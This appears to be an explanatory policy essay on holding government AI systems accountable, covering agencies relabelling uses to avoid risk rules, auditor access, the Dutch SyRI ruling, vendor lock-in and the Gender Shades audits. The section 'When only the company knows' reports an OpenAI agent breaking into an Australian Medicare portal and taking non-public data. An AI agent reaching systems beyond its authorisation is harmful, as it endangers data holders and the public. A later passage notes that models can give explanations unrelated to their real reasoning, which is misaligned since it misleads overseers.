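The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. The trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standard. Veterans Affairs documented its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact and the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one,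 which freed those uses from the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The reporters found hardly any waivers, perhaps because relabelling a use is easier than waiving the requirements for it.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. Outside experts could only guess why. ICE also moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards. Another part of the department downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers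 without giving a reason.

FedScoop had earlier found that ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before finishing the impact assessment. The deadline did lead some agencies to stop or pause programs. But each agency classified its own systems, so those with the most to lose could also comply formally without changing their practices.

### What counts as a principal basis

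Much of the evasion depends on the words "principal basis". According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 register and labelled 12% of them high-impact. They decided that another 110 uses, presumed high-impact under the memorandum, were not high-impact, often because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

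In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, encouraged this reading. Its memo told agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports. The argument is that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning provides the justification for the decision. That would be fair if officials did so, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that they often don't, and a busy recruiter may never look at an applicant whom the software ranked 300th.

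Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis for it. Her test would cover more systems and cost agencies more, but it would leave less room for argument.

Someone outside the agency could also check how it labels its AI uses. The Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general said it needed better ways of classifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Congress's auditors had found a similar weakness at Homeland Security, which did not verify whether it had described its register entries correctly, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

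Even an honest entry may give a claimant little information, because the descriptions are typically one sentence long, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*. A register is probably more useful to a journalist or an auditor deciding where to look than to someone who has just been refused.

### Who does the testing

M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer for each impact assessment, but the reviewer can be a colleague from the same agency who did not work on the system. The official who accepts the risk must sign the assessment and see the reviewer's comments, and so can't later claim ignorance. The reviewer may still hesitate to criticise a program the head of the agency wants.

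An agency without access to a supplier's code may test the program by sending it cases and examining the answers. OMB also lets the agency give the supplier test data and receive the results, but then the agency has to trust the supplier to report its own failures.

Outside testers have more independence but less access. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of the field, lists the methods of investigative newsrooms such as ProPublica, including interviews, data donated by users and automated collection from websites. These methods work on a product that anyone can use but work badly on a benefits program that only the department can run, so the law has to give auditors access. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how such access helped in the Netherlands. Outside auditors obtained data on an algorithm used by DUO, the student-finance agency, and showed that it discriminated, which led to redress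 for the affected students.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that auditors should put every result in a report and enter it in a database, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. Otherwise a company can hide a bad result and nobody can check the auditor's work. The paper cites an analysis of confidential audits by the accounting firm PwC, which researchers and campaigners could not verify.

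Auditors also need agencies to keep the evidence. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* allows agencies to destroy some AI records once they are no longer needed or a later record replaces them. If an agency put its program's working notes in that category, an auditor who arrived a year later might find only the refusal letter.

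### How a Dutch court ended SyRI

A court can remove a system that its owner wants to keep. SyRI was a Dutch government system for finding possible fraud in benefits, tax and employment. It linked records from several public bodies and gave people points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's total passed a cut-off, analysts decided whether to send a "risk report" to the investigating body.

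Civil-rights organisations and two writers sued in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. In February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court accepted that fighting fraud justified linking people's records. It also rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI had not worked, because the convention did not require the government to prove in advance that it would. The court ruled against SyRI because nobody outside the government could check it. The government kept the warning signs and the model secret, and did not have to tell people that it had flagged them. It had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent bias against poor people or immigrants.

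The claimants therefore did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, which would have been almost impossible given the system's secrecy. They also challenged the law behind the whole system, whereas families in the childcare-benefits scandal challenged the repayments demanded of them.

But getting a court to remove SyRI took almost two years and depended on organisations that could afford to sue. The ruling concerned the legislation "in its current form", so parliament could pass a more open version. The judges did not ask how often SyRI was right, so a government that published how its model worked could probably keep using it for longer even if it was inaccurate.

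### What happens after the switch-off

Withdrawing an AI system can hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a system decides 20,000 benefits claims a week and gets 1,200 (6%) of them wrong. A clerk needs half an hour for each claim, so replacing the system would take about 263 full-time clerks. If the department has kept only 50, they can decide 3,800 claims a week, and the other 16,200 claimants have to wait.

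A partial suspension may be better. If the program refuses 15% of claims, the department could let it keep approving payments and send the 3,000 refusals to the 50 clerks, who would have time to review them all. The department would overpay some people, but nobody would lose their rent money because of a program that had just failed an audit. This works only if the department still has clerks who can do the job.

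Many agencies are moving the other way. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said staff cuts had made it untenable to keep a human involved (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that can't spare people to check a program's decisions is unlikely to have enough people to make those decisions itself. Mackenzie-Gray Scott writes that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it, and that the state has to pay for suspending or replacing a system that turns out to be unlawful. The savings estimates used to justify buying a system seldom account for either.

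### Being able to leave a supplier

A supplier that knows its customer can't leave has less reason to fix faults. The department may not own the code, and its records may be in a format that only the supplier's program can read. To threaten credibly to leave, the department needs a contract that gives it the data in a usable form, a full written account of the system's rules, and the right to keep running the old version while it moves to a replacement. M-25-21 says only that agencies should consider terms that prevent this kind of lock-in.

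The right to inspect matters too, as does what the department may inspect for. From 19 October 2026, new contracts for AI through the US General Services Administration must include a standard clause which, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*, reserves the government's right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that the government should test for bias, but worried that officials could use this vague phrase to reject companies whose content they disliked. A right to measure wrong refusals would be harder to abuse in this way and more useful to claimants.

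Suppliers also have some power. An industry group warned that parts of the clause could keep technology companies out of government work, and Palantir, a large supplier of data software, had asked the government to withdraw an earlier version. If only one company can provide a service, the department may have to drop the terms that would let it leave that supplier.

### Whether bad publicity still moves suppliers

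The best-known evidence for this comes from face-analysis software. In 2018 a public audit called Gender Shades tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It named the companies and found that their products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the products again in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies had released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and those for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product was wrong in 8.66% of cases overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's was wrong in 6.60% and 22.50%.

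The apparently strong effect of being named is uncertain. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows how much they had improved over the same period, and the auditors did not choose the named companies at random. The speed of the new releases is better evidence that publicity mattered.

A later test suggests that companies fix what an audit measures and may neglect the rest. *Saving Face* (2020) compared error rates between the groups with the best and worst results. When the software guessed gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, both of which auditors had already named, and 19.1 for Clarifai. When it guessed age, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were both above 29 points. A supplier of benefits software might likewise correct the holiday-pay rule that newspapers reported and leave a similar mistake about sick pay.

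Publicity can also make companies warier of being tested. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) is based on interviews with people who work on AI products. After bad press, one participant's company had started inviting users to look for faults. Others said fear of new headlines held their companies back, and even the first participant worried about causing another scandal.

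There seems to be no comparable test of companies that sell decision software to governments. Reputation probably affects them less, since claimants rarely know who built the program. A department that wants to cut spending may even like a supplier whose software refuses many people. And when a fault becomes public, a supplier with a long contract can wait for press attention to fade.

Public buyers could restore some of the pressure on suppliers by sharing their test results and naming the supplier in each register entry. A supplier whose system did poorly in one department would then lose contracts elsewhere, which would penalise it much as a liability claim would, without anyone having to sue.

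### When only the company knows

Publicity can't begin until somebody discloses the fault. In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. It belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

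| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get restricted data from one health agency, then enters the Medicare statistics portal and takes public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email about 36 hours after it was sent |
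| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |

The government did not learn of the breach for 83 days, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of them. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable*).

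A supplier that discovers a fault in its own benefits program is in a position similar to OpenAI's, although the portal publishes statistics and does not decide claims, and the agent was not working for the Australian government. For those 83 days, exposure depended mainly on OpenAI searching its own records and choosing to report what it found. A prime minister then publicly criticized the company. Another company might conclude that saying nothing would have been safer.

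A fixed deadline for reporting incidents, with a much heavier penalty for concealment than for the fault itself, would weaken that temptation. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes mandatory incident reporting for public-sector AI. A department could write a similar duty into its contracts and name the officer who must receive the report, so that it doesn't sit in a public inbox. Where a company has no contract with the government, as in the Medicare case, the duty would have to come from a law.

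### When a department should delegate at all

Some programs should perhaps never get permission in the first place. Legislatures have long faced a similar choice with expert agencies, which know more than the politicians who supervise them and may pursue their own aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for lessons in the American law on such delegation. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit on major questions. The agency must consult the public on new rules and give its real reasons for a decision, and a court can check that it did so even if the judges can't assess the technical answer.

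Caputo's analysis, described as preliminary, is about using AI to govern AI, but its conditions fit benefits decisions quite well. Parliament would decide what the program is for and which decisions it may never make. Claimants could comment on the rules before launch, and the program would have to record the actual basis for each refusal.

The comparison between officials and AI models is weakest on the reasons for a decision. An official who invents a justification afterwards risks being contradicted by emails or colleagues. A learned model can produce a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its result, and there may be no other record to check it against. Caputo thinks research into how AI models work may eventually show more about their reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. Until that is possible for a particular model, the legal argument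 for delegating to it is weaker than the argument for delegating to a program with readable rules.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts tasks by how much they vary and how badly an error could harm someone's rights. Varied tasks with serious consequences are unsuitable for AI, and routine ones with minor, reversible consequences are suitable. Routine tasks with serious consequences may be the hardest to judge, because automation bias grows when a program is nearly always right. Many benefit claims fall into this last group. A department could reasonably automate approvals, where a mistake costs public money, and automate refusals only while it still has enough trained staff to go back to deciding them by hand.
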